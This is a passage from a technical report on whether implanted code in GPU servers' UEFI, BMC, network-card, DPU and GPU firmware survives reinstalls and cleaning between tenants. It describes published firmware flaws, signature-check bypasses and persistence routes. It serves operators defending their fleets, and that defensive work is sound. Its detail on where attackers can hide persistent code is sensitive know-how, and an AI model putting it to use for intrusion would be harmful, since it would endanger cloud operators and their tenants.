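Nobody had reported a real attack using the flaw by then, although exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories. Anthropic expects critical UEFI fixes to take six to twelve months, or longer, to reach machines already in use.

Until then, operators can reduce the exposure. PixieFail, a group of nine flaws in the same EDK II package, became public in January 2024. In response, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommended turning off PXE where nobody uses it and isolating the network on which servers start. An operator who reprovisions over PXE can't simply turn it off, but on many servers Ironic can have the BMC present the temporary system as a virtual disc, which avoids the PXE driver. Otherwise, isolation is the main protection. The lasting remedy is a UEFI update,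 which the default cleaning cycle does not install.

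## Does code in the UEFI and BMC flash survive?

Code in the UEFI and BMC flash survives an operating-system reinstall and a reset to factory settings. A normal firmware update overwrites most of it, provided the update tool performs the write. The UEFI and BMC code are stored on separate chips, so cleaning one leaves the other unchanged.

### What the UEFI flash holds

Boot code and drivers take up most of the UEFI flash. Surve and colleagues describe a nested structure, in which the chip holds firmware volumes made up of files, and each file holds segments. A server's UEFI typically has hundreds of these files, and an intruder needs to change or add only one.

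Some of this code keeps running after the operating system has started. x86 processors have an isolated mode, System Management Mode, which handles jobs such as power management and is hidden from the operating system. Its code can come from the same chip, so altered code there may keep running long after start-up.

The processor vendor's firmware is usually stored on the same flash chip as the UEFI. On Intel servers it runs on the management engine, a small controller inside the PCH, and on AMD servers it runs on a security processor that starts before the main cores. Some server makers include this region in UEFI updates and others don't, and some update tools skip it unless the administrator requests it.

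The variable area holds the settings and the Secure Boot keys. The Platform Key controls changes to the Key Exchange Key, which controls changes to two lists, one of allowed boot loaders and drivers and one of forbidden ones. An intruder who can change these variables can make the server accept a malicious boot loader without altering any UEFI code.

A reinstall does write to this one area. The installer normally adds a boot entry that points to the new boot loader, and Surve and colleagues note that it may also install Secure Boot keys. The installer leaves the other variables unchanged. A normal UEFI update generally keeps the variables, and a reset to defaults changes only the variables. The reset may not restore the Secure Boot keys, so Ironic has a separate step for them.

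According to an NVIDIA change log, the DGX H100 has two features that help here. Since BMC firmware version 23.09.20, operators can clear the UEFI's variable storage over Redfish. UEFI version 1.05.03 added an option that stops the operating system from changing UEFI variables while it runs. That option seems well worth turning on for servers rented to strangers.

### Disk bootkits and flash implants

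A bootkit is malware that takes control while a computer is starting. Segal, Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues (2025), in *UEFI Memory Forensics*, sort known bootkits by the place they load from. Twelve of those on the list come from real attacks: seven loaded from the SPI flash, four from the disk's EFI System Partition and one, Thunderstrike, from an option ROM. (Surve and colleagues class Thunderstrike as a demonstration, which would leave eleven.)

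The four on the disk are BlackLotus, ESPecter, FinSpy and Glupteba. Erasing the whole disk removes their code, but reinstalling without a full erase may leave it in place, because many installers keep an existing EFI System Partition and add their own files to it.

Published descriptions sometimes get the location wrong. Surve and colleagues say FinSpy resides in the UEFI firmware and is unaffected by system changes, but they also say it replaces the Windows Boot Manager, which is a file on the disk. Segal and colleagues place FinSpy on the EFI System Partition, which fits better with replacing that file. BlackLotus's boot loader was on the disk, but Surve and colleagues also list BlackLotus among attacks that tamper with UEFI variables, and wiping the disk doesn't undo changes to those variables.

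LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand lived in the flash chip:

- **LoJax** (2018) added a driver to the UEFI. It had its own code for reading and writing Windows disks, so the firmware could put the malware's files back after a reinstall. The attackers installed it from within Windows, once they had administrator rights.
- **MoonBounce** (2022) added no file. The attackers altered an existing component, the core that loads the UEFI's other drivers.
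- **CosmicStrand** (2022) was an altered driver in the UEFI of particular motherboards. How it got there is unclear. Surve and colleagues mention physical access and the supply chain, but only as speculation.

According to Surve and colleagues, all three survived both a reinstall and a disk replacement. To remove LoJax, ESET advised reflashing the chip with a clean image made for that motherboard, or replacing the motherboard if reflashing was impossible. The same remedy should work for the other two, since their code was in the same kind of chip.

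Researchers found all three on PCs running Windows, and nobody has published a case of one on a GPU server. They are still good evidence that code in a server's UEFI would survive a disk wipe, because it sits in the same kind of flash, which the wipe doesn't touch. But they are a poor guide to how likely such an attack is on a modern server, which may have protections that those PCs lacked.

### What the BMC flash holds

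On servers, the BMC normally has its own flash chip, separate from the BIOS flash. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) reports this layout on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF motherboard.

OpenBMC, an open-source operating system for BMCs, has the clearest public maps of the BMC's flash. OpenBMC's *phosphor*, a change to the project's build files, lists the size of each region on 32 MB and 128 MB chips, and Bytedance's *openbmc-flash-layout-64.dtsi* (2020) does the same for 64 MB chips.

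| Region | What it does | 32 MB chip | 64 MB chip | 128 MB chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | Starts the BMC | 384 KB | 896 KB | 896 KB |
| Boot-loader variables | Hold start-up settings and flags | 128 KB | 128 KB | 128 KB |
| Kernel | Runs the core of the BMC's Linux system | 4.25 MB | 9 MB | 9 MB |
| Root file system | Holds the BMC's programs | 23.25 MB | 32 MB | 86 MB |
| Writable area | Holds accounts, passwords and settings | 4 MB | 22 MB | 32 MB |

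The root file system is read-only, and in OpenBMC's default layout a writable area is overlaid on it. When a program opens a file, it gets the copy in the writable area if there is one, and otherwise the original. Administrators can therefore change passwords and settings without changing the program image.

A factory reset discards the overlay. *static layout* (Yu, 2018) added this feature to OpenBMC's default layout. The reset command sets a flag in the boot-loader variables, which causes the BMC's start-up code to clear the writable area at the next restart. Yu's test confirmed that everything in that area was gone and that the BMC behaved like a new one. *BMC Code Mgmt* (Tritz) describes an equivalent for a layout that uses storage volumes, where the BMC deletes and recreates the writable volume.

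Neither procedure writes to the boot loader, the kernel or the root file system. On the three chips in the table, the writable area is between an eighth and about a third of the flash, and the rest stays unchanged. This suits a feature meant to get an administrator back into a misconfigured BMC, because it needs no firmware file and can't leave the BMC without working software. But "behaves like a new one" describes only the settings. The start-up code that acts on the flag also comes from the unchanged part, so altered code could ignore the flag or put something back after the reset.

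According to OpenBMC, a normal update writes each new image to the partition of the same name and carries over the files on an approved list in the writable area. If the update package has no image for a partition, that partition keeps its old contents.

| Region | Does a reinstall write it? | Does a normal update write it? | Does a reset to defaults write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UEFI flash** | | | |
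| Boot code and drivers | No | Yes | No |
| Processor vendor's firmware | No | Only if the package includes it | No |
| Settings | Usually only the boot entries | Mostly no | Yes |
| Secure Boot keys | Rarely | Mostly no | Often only through a separate reset |
| **BMC flash** | | | |
| Boot loader | No | Only if the package includes it | No |
| Boot-loader variables | No | Mostly no | Only the reset flag |
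| Kernel and root file system | No | Yes | No |
| Writable area | No | Mostly no | Yes |

Other BMC firmware differs in detail, but Ivanov (2025) reports in *Broken Trust* that Supermicro's image for its X12STW-F board has the same main parts: a boot loader, a kernel and a root file system. If a BMC has both an SPI flash and an eMMC, as Dell's does, an operator has to know which of the two an update writes to.

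On some BMCs, a reset doesn't even clear everything an intruder has added to the configuration. HD Moore, founder of the network-security company runZero, presented a large study of BMCs, *Lights Out*, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Lights Out* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-65221, in how one unnamed vendor's BMCs restore a saved configuration. The configuration archive has no signature, and a malicious one can add a file that the BMC runs with full privileges at every start. Adding the file involves no firmware write, and a reset does not remove it. Moore demonstrated the flaw on about four generations of hardware but rated its severity only medium, presumably because an attacker must already be able to restore a configuration.

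### How one chip can reinfect the other

Code running from either chip can reach the other. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a study of BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. They also found an interface through which the BMC could read and write the server's UEFI flash, and they used it to change UEFI variables and turn off Secure Boot. The work, which Moore says was presented in 2023, directly demonstrates that a compromised BMC can make lasting changes to the UEFI flash.

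An intruder who controls the BMC may not need to change the UEFI flash. On Dell servers, the BMC is designed to present virtual disks to the UEFI, which runs code from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that an intruder can use this feature through a compromised BMC, so a server with clean UEFI flash could still run the intruder's code at each start.

Attacks from the operating system on the BMC matter more to a cloud operator than attacks in the other direction, because the tenant starts out with control of the operating system. Two common BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, have hardware bridges that let an administrator of the server's operating system read and write all of the BMC's memory, including the controller for its flash, unless firmware switches the bridges off. The problem became public in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260, but according to Moore, affected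 parts kept shipping for years. On OpenBMC, the operating system can also send IPMI commands without credentials over KCS, the local channel between the server and its BMC, and those commands carry full administrator rights.

If an operator reflashes the UEFI while an altered BMC is still running, the BMC may alter it again. It is safer to rewrite the BMC first, with the main processors off, and then the UEFI. This works only if the altered BMC installs its own update, and the iLOBleed implant on HPE servers simulated the update without installing it.

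Closing the local channel to the BMC reduces the risk from tenants, and Moore says providers of rented physical servers disable KCS for this reason. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA added support for securing KCS in UEFI version 1.01.03 and an option to restrict the operating system's IPMI access in version 1.05.03.

### AMI: an open door on an eight-GPU server

Many published BMC flaws give an attacker access but aren't evidence that the attacker's code would survive reimaging. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* described one of these flaws, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. An attacker could bypass the login on the Redfish interface by forging part of a web request.

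The affected machines include HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. Eclypsium ran the XD670's then-latest BMC firmware in an emulator and created an administrator account without logging in. Eclypsium also confirmed the flaw on an Asus server and, by analysing code alone, on an ASRock Rack server. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems were visible on the internet.

Eclypsium lists firmware tampering and permanent motherboard damage as possible results, but the test showed only access. The new account is in the BMC's writable area, so it would survive a reinstall, but a factory reset should delete it. Attackers later used the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that the US government added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on that list.

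SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA and other companies use AMI's BMC firmware in their products. It lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as the makers with servers confirmed to be affected. AMI has released a fix to the server makers.

### Supermicro: altered firmware that passed the check

On Supermicro hardware, researchers at the security company Binarly got altered code into the flash and saw it run when the BMC started.

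In January 2025, Supermicro published a fix for a flaw that NVIDIA researchers had found in how Supermicro BMCs check new firmware images. The BMC hashes the signed regions of the image and compares the result with the vendor's signature, but it took the list of regions to hash from the uploaded image, so an altered image could pass. Binarly's Anton Ivanov bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in a different Supermicro board. Both findings were made public in September 2025. Supermicro fixed those too, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how he bypassed the new fixes on both boards.

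Ivanov replaced the boot loader on the X12STW-F and changed the kernel on the X13SEM-F. The altered code was in the flash, so it would survive a reinstall and a factory reset. An attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC, which a tenant shouldn't have, but a login flaw like AMI's can provide it. Both boards have a single processor, so Binarly did not test an eight-GPU server, but Ivanov says a wide range of Supermicro products use the same kind of check as the X12STW-F.

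Supermicro released its third round of fixes in January 2026, and Ivanov considers the issue resolved in version 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. The new checks also block downgrades to older images. Before this release, the X13SEM-F accepted an older, vulnerable version, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

Two weaknesses remain. Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the old images still have valid signatures and only the other checks block them. On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control could skip it.

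### The runZero findings of 2026

Moore's much broader study used decompilers and several AI models to analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, then tested some of the results on nine physical servers. It produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, including nine critical and 14 high-severity findings. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists the affected firmware as OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu.

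Most of the findings require a valid login to exploit. Four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, give an attacker administrator rights without credentials, but that access alone does not show persistence. Moore treats going from full control of the BMC's software to control of its stored firmware as a separate, difficult step. The configuration flaw described earlier does show persistence. TechSpot reports that Supermicro, H3C and Dell have weaknesses that would let someone with administrator rights install a lasting implant or replace the keys that verify firmware.

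On 15 September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. The flaws matter for GPU servers because some NVIDIA products run firmware derived from OpenBMC. TechSpot names NVIDIA among the vendors affected by the login flaws, although the only NVIDIA product in Moore's chart of attack chains is the BlueField-3 DPU.

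Moore counted 82,455 BMCs reachable from the public internet. The total was 125,430 with related devices such as serial consoles, and an attacker could take over 22.9% of these devices without credentials. Using only previously known flaws, an attacker could take over 2.0%. On corporate internal networks, where Moore had data on 130,448 devices, the share was 29.2%.

The gap between the public and internal figures is probably smaller than it looks, because Moore's public total includes 27,796 honeypots (decoy systems that imitate BMCs). Without them, the public figure would also be about 29%. A private management network keeps outsiders from reaching its BMCs, but those BMCs appear to be no better protected than public ones.

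Press reports gave higher numbers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* and TechSpot both reported about 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of them vulnerable. TechSpot added that as many as 75,000 had a password flaw known since 2013. These figures are hard to reconcile with Moore's slides, the better source, which list only 50,945 public devices that answered IPMI and 23,288 that gave away the password data.

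The 2013 flaw is in the IPMI standard. The BMC sends a value computed from the account's password before the user has authenticated, and an attacker can test guesses against that value offline. No firmware update can fix this while IPMI stays on. In May 2026, researchers at Lava used the same weakness to recover the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider, according to BTW Media. They did not log in, and they say the provider later fixed the exposure. The example is small and shows only a way to gain access, but it is one of the few that involve a GPU cloud.

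### What signatures and ERoTs change

A signature check on updates blocks the easiest way to alter the flash, which is to give the updater an altered image. It doesn't help if the attacker can write to the chip by another route, such as the ASPEED bridges. A start-up check, like the ERoT's, covers that case too, because it examines the stored code however it got there and should stop altered code from running.

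A start-up check protects only the parts of the image it covers. The X13SEM-F has a root of trust, but Ivanov found that it checked only the boot loader, so the altered kernel ran. No fixed signature can cover the UEFI variables or the BMC's writable area, because their contents change in normal use. A server can therefore pass its start-up check with an extra administrator account or an attacker's Secure Boot key still in place.

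Secure Boot is no substitute for either check, because the UEFI verifies the boot loader's signature and altered UEFI code can skip that step. Intel and AMD processors can check the first UEFI code before running it, but only if the board's maker turned the feature on.

Protection varies a good deal from board to board:

- **DGX H100.** The UEFI and the BMC each have an ERoT.
- **Supermicro, 8th to 11th generation.** Chen and Oswald describe weak encryption and signing of BMC firmware on an 11th-generation board, and cite Eclypsium's work showing that an attacker could alter the firmware on all four generations. Cloudborne relied on the same weakness.
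- **Supermicro, 12th generation.** Supermicro told Chen and Oswald in 2022 that these boards had secure boot and secure updates for the BMC. The X12STW-F belongs to this generation, and Ivanov got an altered boot loader onto it anyway.
- **Boards with older BMC chips.** Ivanov recommends turning on the root of trust where the hardware supports it, and gives the ASPEED AST2600 as an example. Many servers still in use have the older AST2400 or AST2500.
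- **Two vendors that Moore does not name.** For one, Moore found only a checksum protecting the firmware image, which catches accidental damage but which anyone can recalculate. The other's BMC reads its verification key from a file that an intruder can replace.

Servers that other makers build around NVIDIA's HGX assembly include the ERoTs on its GPU tray, but these don't check the motherboard's UEFI or BMC. A buyer has to ask the server maker, for each model, whether anything checks the stored UEFI and BMC code at start-up and whether that check extends past the boot loader.

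## Does code on network cards and DPUs survive?

Code on a network card survives an operating-system reinstall, a disk wipe and a default cleaning cycle. Everything on a DPU survives them too, including a complete operating system separate from the server's. An ordinary network card keeps its code in one flash chip, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU has several separate memories. A standard installation of the DPU's software skips some of these memories unless the operator supplies a password.

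### What a ConnectX-7 keeps in its flash

Each of the ten ConnectX-7 devices in a DGX H100 has 32 megabytes of flash, part of which holds the device firmware. This firmware runs on the network chip, not the server's processors. However, a network card copies data directly into and out of the server's main memory, so altered device firmware could read or change that memory. An IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, can prevent this if the operating system uses it strictly.

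The same chip can hold several option ROMs, which the server's processors do run. NVIDIA's *Deploying BlueField Software from Host* includes a sample query of a BlueField-3 that lists four: a PXE driver for older BIOS-style start-up, a UEFI network driver, and two UEFI drivers for the network and storage devices that the card can imitate. Each has its own version number, so the firmware version alone doesn't identify them.

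The flash also stores settings, such as whether a port uses InfiniBand or Ethernet and whether the card offers its option ROMs to the server. A firmware update normally keeps these settings, but a separate NVIDIA command resets them to their factory values.

### From the card's flash to the server's processors

During start-up, the UEFI firmware checks each PCIe device for an option ROM. If it finds one, it copies the ROM's image into main memory and reads a header that gives the image's format and processor type. When Secure Boot is on, the firmware then checks the copy against its allowed and forbidden lists. If the check passes, the firmware runs the driver in the image with the same privileges as its own built-in drivers, and can then use the card to boot the server over the network.

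Secure Boot doesn't check the device firmware, because that code never runs on the server's processors. It also accepts an old driver with a known flaw until somebody adds that driver to the forbidden list. Card makers mostly rely on a Microsoft key for their drivers' signatures, and for years the same key also covered other companies' boot loaders. Microsoft has since created a separate key for option ROMs, so an owner can accept the cards' drivers without accepting those boot loaders. A server runs the BIOS-style PXE driver only in a compatibility mode, where Secure Boot does not apply.

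If the signature check fails, the UEFI should refuse to run the altered driver, but the driver stays on the card. It could run later if somebody turned Secure Boot off or moved the card to another server.

An owner who never boots from a card can turn off its option ROMs in the UEFI setup menu. On a BlueField-3, this prevents NVIDIA's deferred updates, which prepare new firmware while the card keeps working, because they need the server's UEFI to run the card's option ROM.

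Cleaning a single suspect card may not be enough. According to NVIDIA's *Burning the Image on ConnectX® Family Devices*, on some platforms the UEFI driver stored on one card also controls the server's other cards of the same type. An altered driver on one card could therefore control all of them.

### Why a disk wipe misses the card

A disk wipe doesn't change the flash on a network card, because it sends erase commands only to drives, and the server can't address that flash as a drive. The server can change the flash only by sending firmware commands to the network chip.

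Operators normally rewrite the flash with NVIDIA's tool, flint. NVIDIA lists an option that skips the write when the versions match, so a forced rewrite requires leaving that option off.

On older cards, the option ROM may need to be handled separately. NVIDIA's *Managing an Expansion ROM Image* describes one command that installs or replaces only the ROM and another that reads it back to a file. The open-source version of NVIDIA's tool, mstflint, has an option to use the ROM in the new image instead of keeping the one already on the card. This suggests some cards keep the old ROM by default, in which case an altered ROM could survive a firmware write that appears complete. On newer cards that accept only signed firmware, the ROM probably arrives as part of the signed image.

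### BlueField-3, a second computer in the server

BlueField-3 combines a network chip with 8 or 16 Arm processor cores and 16 or 32 gigabytes of main memory. Some models also have their own BMC. NVIDIA lists the following memories for the card. Contents marked "probably" are inferred from the memories' names and sizes.

| Memory | Capacity | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SPI flash | 32 MB | Network firmware, with its option ROMs and settings |
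| eMMC | 40 GB | Boot firmware for the Arm cores |
| SSD | 128 GB | The Arm cores' operating system, logs and applications |
| BMC image flash | Two chips of 64 MB | The BMC's firmware |
| BMC configuration flash | 512 MB | The BMC's settings, and probably its golden images |
| "UVPS" EEPROM | 256 KB | Probably the Arm side's UEFI settings |
| FRU EEPROM | 16 KB | The card's identity and parameters |

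The card also has a security chip that checks the BMC's firmware and has its own updatable firmware. NVIDIA calls this chip the CEC in some documents and an ERoT in others.

Reimaging the server doesn't change any of these memories. The SSD is the easiest to overlook because it is an ordinary disk with an ordinary Linux system on it. But it is connected to the card's Arm cores, so an erasure tool running on the server can't detect it. An operator can make a BlueField appear to the server as an NVMe drive, but erasing that drive erases the storage behind it and normally leaves the card's own system intact.

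An intruder who gains administrator rights on the Arm cores can therefore persist without altering any firmware, by putting an ordinary program on the card's SSD. The program would survive every reinstall of the server. This is probably the easiest way to persist on a DPU, because the signature checks on boot firmware don't cover ordinary files. It is also the easiest to remove, since fully erasing the SSD and reinstalling the card's operating system deletes the program.

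Whether a tenant can replace the card's software depends partly on RShim, an interface for sending boot images to the card and reading its logs. Both the server and the card's BMC can use it. NVIDIA ships the card on the assumption that the server is trustworthy. *Installation for DPU Mode*, an NVIDIA document, tells operators to turn off the server's RShim access after installing the software. If a server rental provider skips that step, a tenant with administrator rights may be able to install different software on the card.

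A provisioning system needs separate steps for the card. For example, NVIDIA's *DPU Provisioning Failures* lists distinct Infra Controller states for reprovisioning a DPU, including one for a DPU in a server that is already assigned.

### What a standard software bundle rewrites

NVIDIA distributes BlueField software in bundles. The full bundle overwrites the card's boot partition with a new copy of Ubuntu and updates the firmware, according to NVIDIA's *BF-Bundle Installation and Upgrade*. A smaller bundle contains only firmware and leaves the operating system in place. Operators can change what either one does with a configuration file, and the defaults in NVIDIA's *Customizing BlueField Software Deployment* differ from store to store:

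- **Arm boot firmware.** The installer always updates it when the bundle arrives over RShim. In a network installation it does so by default, but the operator can turn this off.
- **Operating system.** The installer writes it to the SSD unless the operator chooses another device. The operator can mark one partition to keep, and any file in that partition survives. An older system in the eMMC's general storage might survive too, since the SSD is the default target.
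- **Network firmware.** The installer updates it only if the version differs. A setting called FORCE_NIC_FW_UPDATE makes it write a matching version as well, but the default is "no".
- **BMC, security chip and golden images.** Updates are on by default, but they need the BMC's password in the configuration file, and the installer has no default for it. NVIDIA lists no force setting for these components.
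- **Arm-side UEFI settings.** Most stay as they are unless the file specifies new values or a reset. The Secure Boot keys have a reset setting of their own.

The shortest installation command in NVIDIA's instructions uses no configuration file. It installs a new operating system on the card but leaves the BMC, its security chip and the golden images as the last tenant left them. It also doesn't replace the network firmware if that was already at the bundle's version.

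The server's own BMC can also update the card's firmware using PLDM, a standard protocol for managing devices in a server. NVIDIA's PLDM image for BlueField-3 includes the card's network, Arm boot, BMC and security-chip firmware, but not the Arm operating system.

| Method | Network firmware | Arm boot firmware | Arm operating system | BMC and security chip | Golden images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
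| Reimaging the server | No | No | No | No | No |
| Full bundle, no BMC password | If the version differs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full bundle with BMC password | If the version differs | Yes | Yes | Updated | Updated |
| Firmware-only bundle with BMC password | If the version differs | Yes | No | Updated | Updated |
| PLDM image | Updated | Updated | No | Updated | Not listed |

Firmware marked "Updated" in the table is not necessarily rewritten. For example, the BMC's update service skips a golden image whose version matches the stored one, and the bundle installer may well do the same because it uses that service.

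The new code also may not start running immediately. By default, the installer doesn't restart the BMC, so the old BMC firmware keeps running until someone restarts it. On a card in DPU mode, NVIDIA also requires an orderly shutdown of the Arm system before the server reboots. Without it, the Arm system doesn't restart, and only the new network firmware takes effect.

Even with the correct password in the configuration file, older versions of the installer could install a new operating system and leave the BMC untouched. The installer tried to get a network address for its link to the BMC from a DHCP server. If there was none, the request failed silently after 300 seconds, and the installer skipped every BMC-related update without trying the fixed address meant as a fallback. NVIDIA has since fixed this fault.

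### NVIDIA's bare-metal reprovisioning flow

NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes a more thorough restoration procedure run by the card's own BMC. The BMC keeps two golden images, which are known good copies of the Arm boot firmware and the network firmware. It restores both, then has the card fetch a full software bundle from the network.

The procedure works only on BlueField-3 and later, and only in DPU mode, in which the Arm cores run their own system and control the card's traffic. In NIC mode, the card behaves like an ordinary adapter. DPUs ship in DPU mode by default, but NVIDIA ships its SuperNICs, a related line of BlueField cards for GPU clusters, in NIC mode. A GPU server may therefore contain BlueField hardware that the procedure can't restore in its default mode.

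An administrator starts the procedure from inside the card's BMC, and it then runs in this order:

1. The BMC checks that the card's PCIe slot is in reset, and stops if it is not. The server can't be using the card while this is going on.
2. It reads both golden images from its own memory and resets the card's main chip.
3. It sends the Arm boot firmware over RShim, and the card writes it to storage.
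4. It does the same with the network firmware. The default time limit for restoring the golden images is 15 minutes.
5. It sets the card to boot from the network. The card downloads a software bundle from a server that the operator has prepared and installs it. The default limit for this stage is 60 minutes.
6. It puts the normal boot order back and resets the card again, which activates the network firmware from the bundle. The operator can have the procedure stop before this reset and power-cycle the card later.

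The golden boot firmware arrives over RShim, so the card shouldn't need the code in its eMMC to start the restoration. This is an advantage over an ordinary update, in which altered firmware may be the code that installs its own replacement.

It also helps that the golden images are older than the current firmware. In the July 2026 bundle, the network firmware is version 32.50.1002, but the golden copy is 32.47.1026. If the BMC holds that golden copy, the card goes back to the older version in step 4. The bundle's installer then finds a different version in step 5 and writes the new one, even with its force setting off. The drawback is that the card runs older firmware while it boots from the network, including any flaws NVIDIA has since fixed.

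The BMC that runs the procedure keeps its firmware, accounts and settings, and the security chip keeps its firmware, unless the bundle's configuration includes the BMC password. *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* doesn't mention resetting the network card's settings. As with the server's own chips, an operator should rewrite a suspect BMC first, preferably from outside the card.

A compromised BMC could do more harm by blocking or faking the restoration than by supplying altered boot firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Updating Platform Firmware*, permanent code in the main chip checks the key for the Arm boot firmware against a hash stored in fuses, and refuses to run the firmware if the check fails. But an older, genuine image with a known flaw might still pass. Moore's 2026 chart of attack chains against BMCs includes the BlueField-3, so the concern isn't purely theoretical.

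To check whether the final installation worked, the BMC waits for three messages to appear in the RShim log in a fixed order: the network firmware update is done, installation has finished, and Linux is up. But NVIDIA provides a command that lets users of the Arm system write their own entries to that log, so the messages are weak evidence if that system is suspected of being compromised.

### How the golden images get updated

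The factory normally installs the first golden images. An operator can later update them through a software bundle (using the BMC password), with a tool on the BMC itself, or over Redfish. Updating over Redfish typically takes one to three minutes per image.

Both the BMC tool and the Redfish service compare versions and skip the write if they match. When the Redfish service skips a write, it reports the task as completed and gives the reason as "Component image is identical". That message is misleading, because NVIDIA describes a comparison of versions, not contents. When an operator adds an image directly on the BMC, the network firmware's version comes from the file name. Both routes have a force option, which a cleaning procedure should use.

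An operator who never updates the golden images keeps the ones from the factory or from the last bundle installed with a password. This doesn't apply to BlueField-2 cards, because NVIDIA's current installer lists golden images as unsupported on them.

### Research on network-card implants

Researchers have published demonstrations of persistence on network cards for about twenty years. *Implementing and Detecting a PCI Rootkit* (John Heasman, 2006) described how malware could be stored in an expansion card's option ROM and return after a reinstall. PCs of that period did not check option ROM signatures.

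In 2010, Guillaume Delugré built a rootkit that ran on a network card's processor. He reverse-engineered the firmware of a Broadcom card that did not check signatures, and replaced it with his own. That same year, Loïc Duflot, Yves-Alexis Perez and colleagues took over a Broadcom card by sending it network packets that exploited a flaw in its remote-management code. From the card, they could attack the computer's memory. Their work is better evidence of how an attacker can gain access than of whether malicious code persists.

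Thunderstrike, an attack that Trammell Hudson presented in December 2014, used the option ROM on a small Apple Ethernet adapter to rewrite the boot flash on a Mac's motherboard. Unplugging the adapter afterward did not remove the attack code. Apple responded by stopping Macs from loading option ROMs during firmware updates.

In February 2020, Eclypsium reported that a widely used Broadcom network chip still accepted unsigned firmware from the operating system. On servers whose BMC shared the chip's network port, altered firmware could read and change the BMC's traffic.

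None of this work involved a ConnectX-7 or a BlueField-3, and there seems to be no public report of an implant found on either. Most of the work is over ten years old. It shows that code on a network card can survive a reinstall, which already follows from the flash being on the card, but it provides much less evidence about whether an intruder could get altered code onto a current NVIDIA card.

### What signed firmware has changed

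Delugré's method required a card that accepted any firmware. NVIDIA's sample query of a BlueField-3 lists "secure-fw" among the card's security attributes, which suggests that the card accepts only signed firmware. If so, administrator rights on the server should not be enough to install altered firmware on the card. Operators can query a ConnectX-7 for the same label, which is useful in a mixed fleet because older cards may lack it.

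BlueField-3 adds the start-up check on the Arm boot firmware, and NVIDIA ships every BlueField-3 with secure boot enabled.

These protections should make altered firmware much harder to install, but Ivanov repeatedly bypassed Supermicro's checks, which is a reason not to treat a signature check as proof that the flash is clean. NVIDIA's protections also cover only its own hardware, so Intel would need to confirm whether its adapters in a DGX H100 are protected.

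## Does code on GPUs and NVSwitches survive?

Most code on GPUs and NVSwitches survives an operating-system reinstall. The VBIOS and settings on each GPU board stay unchanged, as does the firmware of the HMC, the FPGA and the NVSwitches. The exception is the GSP firmware, which a reinstall replaces because the driver loads it from disk. There seems to be no public case of an implant in data-centre GPU firmware.

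### The VBIOS

The VBIOS is a series of images, one after another, in a memory on the GPU board. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* lists four for the GA102, a GPU from NVIDIA's Ampere generation:

- an image for older BIOS-style start-up;
- a UEFI image with a display driver;
- two "secure firmware" images, the second of which holds code for the GPU's own small processors.

The first two have the same format as the option ROMs on network cards, so the server's main processors can run them during start-up. A GPU built only for computing may have less use for a display driver. The GA100, for example, has no display engine.

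The secure firmware runs on the GPU and sets it up after each reset, before the operating system's driver loads. If altered code could run there, it would start before any GPU software from a newly installed disk.

A reinstall doesn't write to this memory. Installing a newer driver shouldn't change it either, because NVIDIA supplies new VBIOS versions for DGX servers separately, in the GPU tray package.

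### The InfoROM

The InfoROM also survives a reinstall, though it holds data rather than code. It contains the board maker's configuration data, power-management data and a record of memory errors. The driver periodically saves "black box" data there, including a running total of driver time, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for managing GPUs.

Some of the settings matter to the next tenant. An operating system administrator can turn off ECC, the error correction for GPU memory, with one nvidia-smi command, and the change persists. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the InfoROM also holds the start-up values of settings that NVIDIA calls "knobs". According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, these include the GPU's confidential computing mode and its NVLink configuration, and changing them doesn't require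 a firmware update. Between tenants, a provider should therefore explicitly set the modes it wants rather than assume that a fresh disk image restores them.

The InfoROM's contents also change in normal use. When the driver detects an uncorrectable memory error, it logs the count and the address there, as NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* describes. On Ampere and later GPUs, nvidia-smi can't clear the lifetime error counts. Two healthy GPUs of the same model will therefore have different contents, so an operator can't detect tampering by comparing them byte for byte.

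NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo* describes a validation function that reads the InfoROM from flash and verifies its checksums. This can detect corruption, but an attacker who can write the data may also be able to recalculate the checksums.

### The GSP firmware

The host loads the firmware for the GSP, the GPU's management processor. The host's disk holds this firmware as ordinary files on Linux and inside kernel modules on FreeBSD, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*. A reinstall replaces it with the new image's copy.

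On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the driver gives the GPU the memory address of a small program called the FMC, which then loads the main GSP firmware. The driver supplies both from the host, so neither needs to be stored in the GPU board's flash.

This makes the GSP firmware the easiest GPU code to clean, but only if the new disk image is trustworthy. A provider that installs an old driver also installs old GSP firmware, including any flaws NVIDIA has since fixed.

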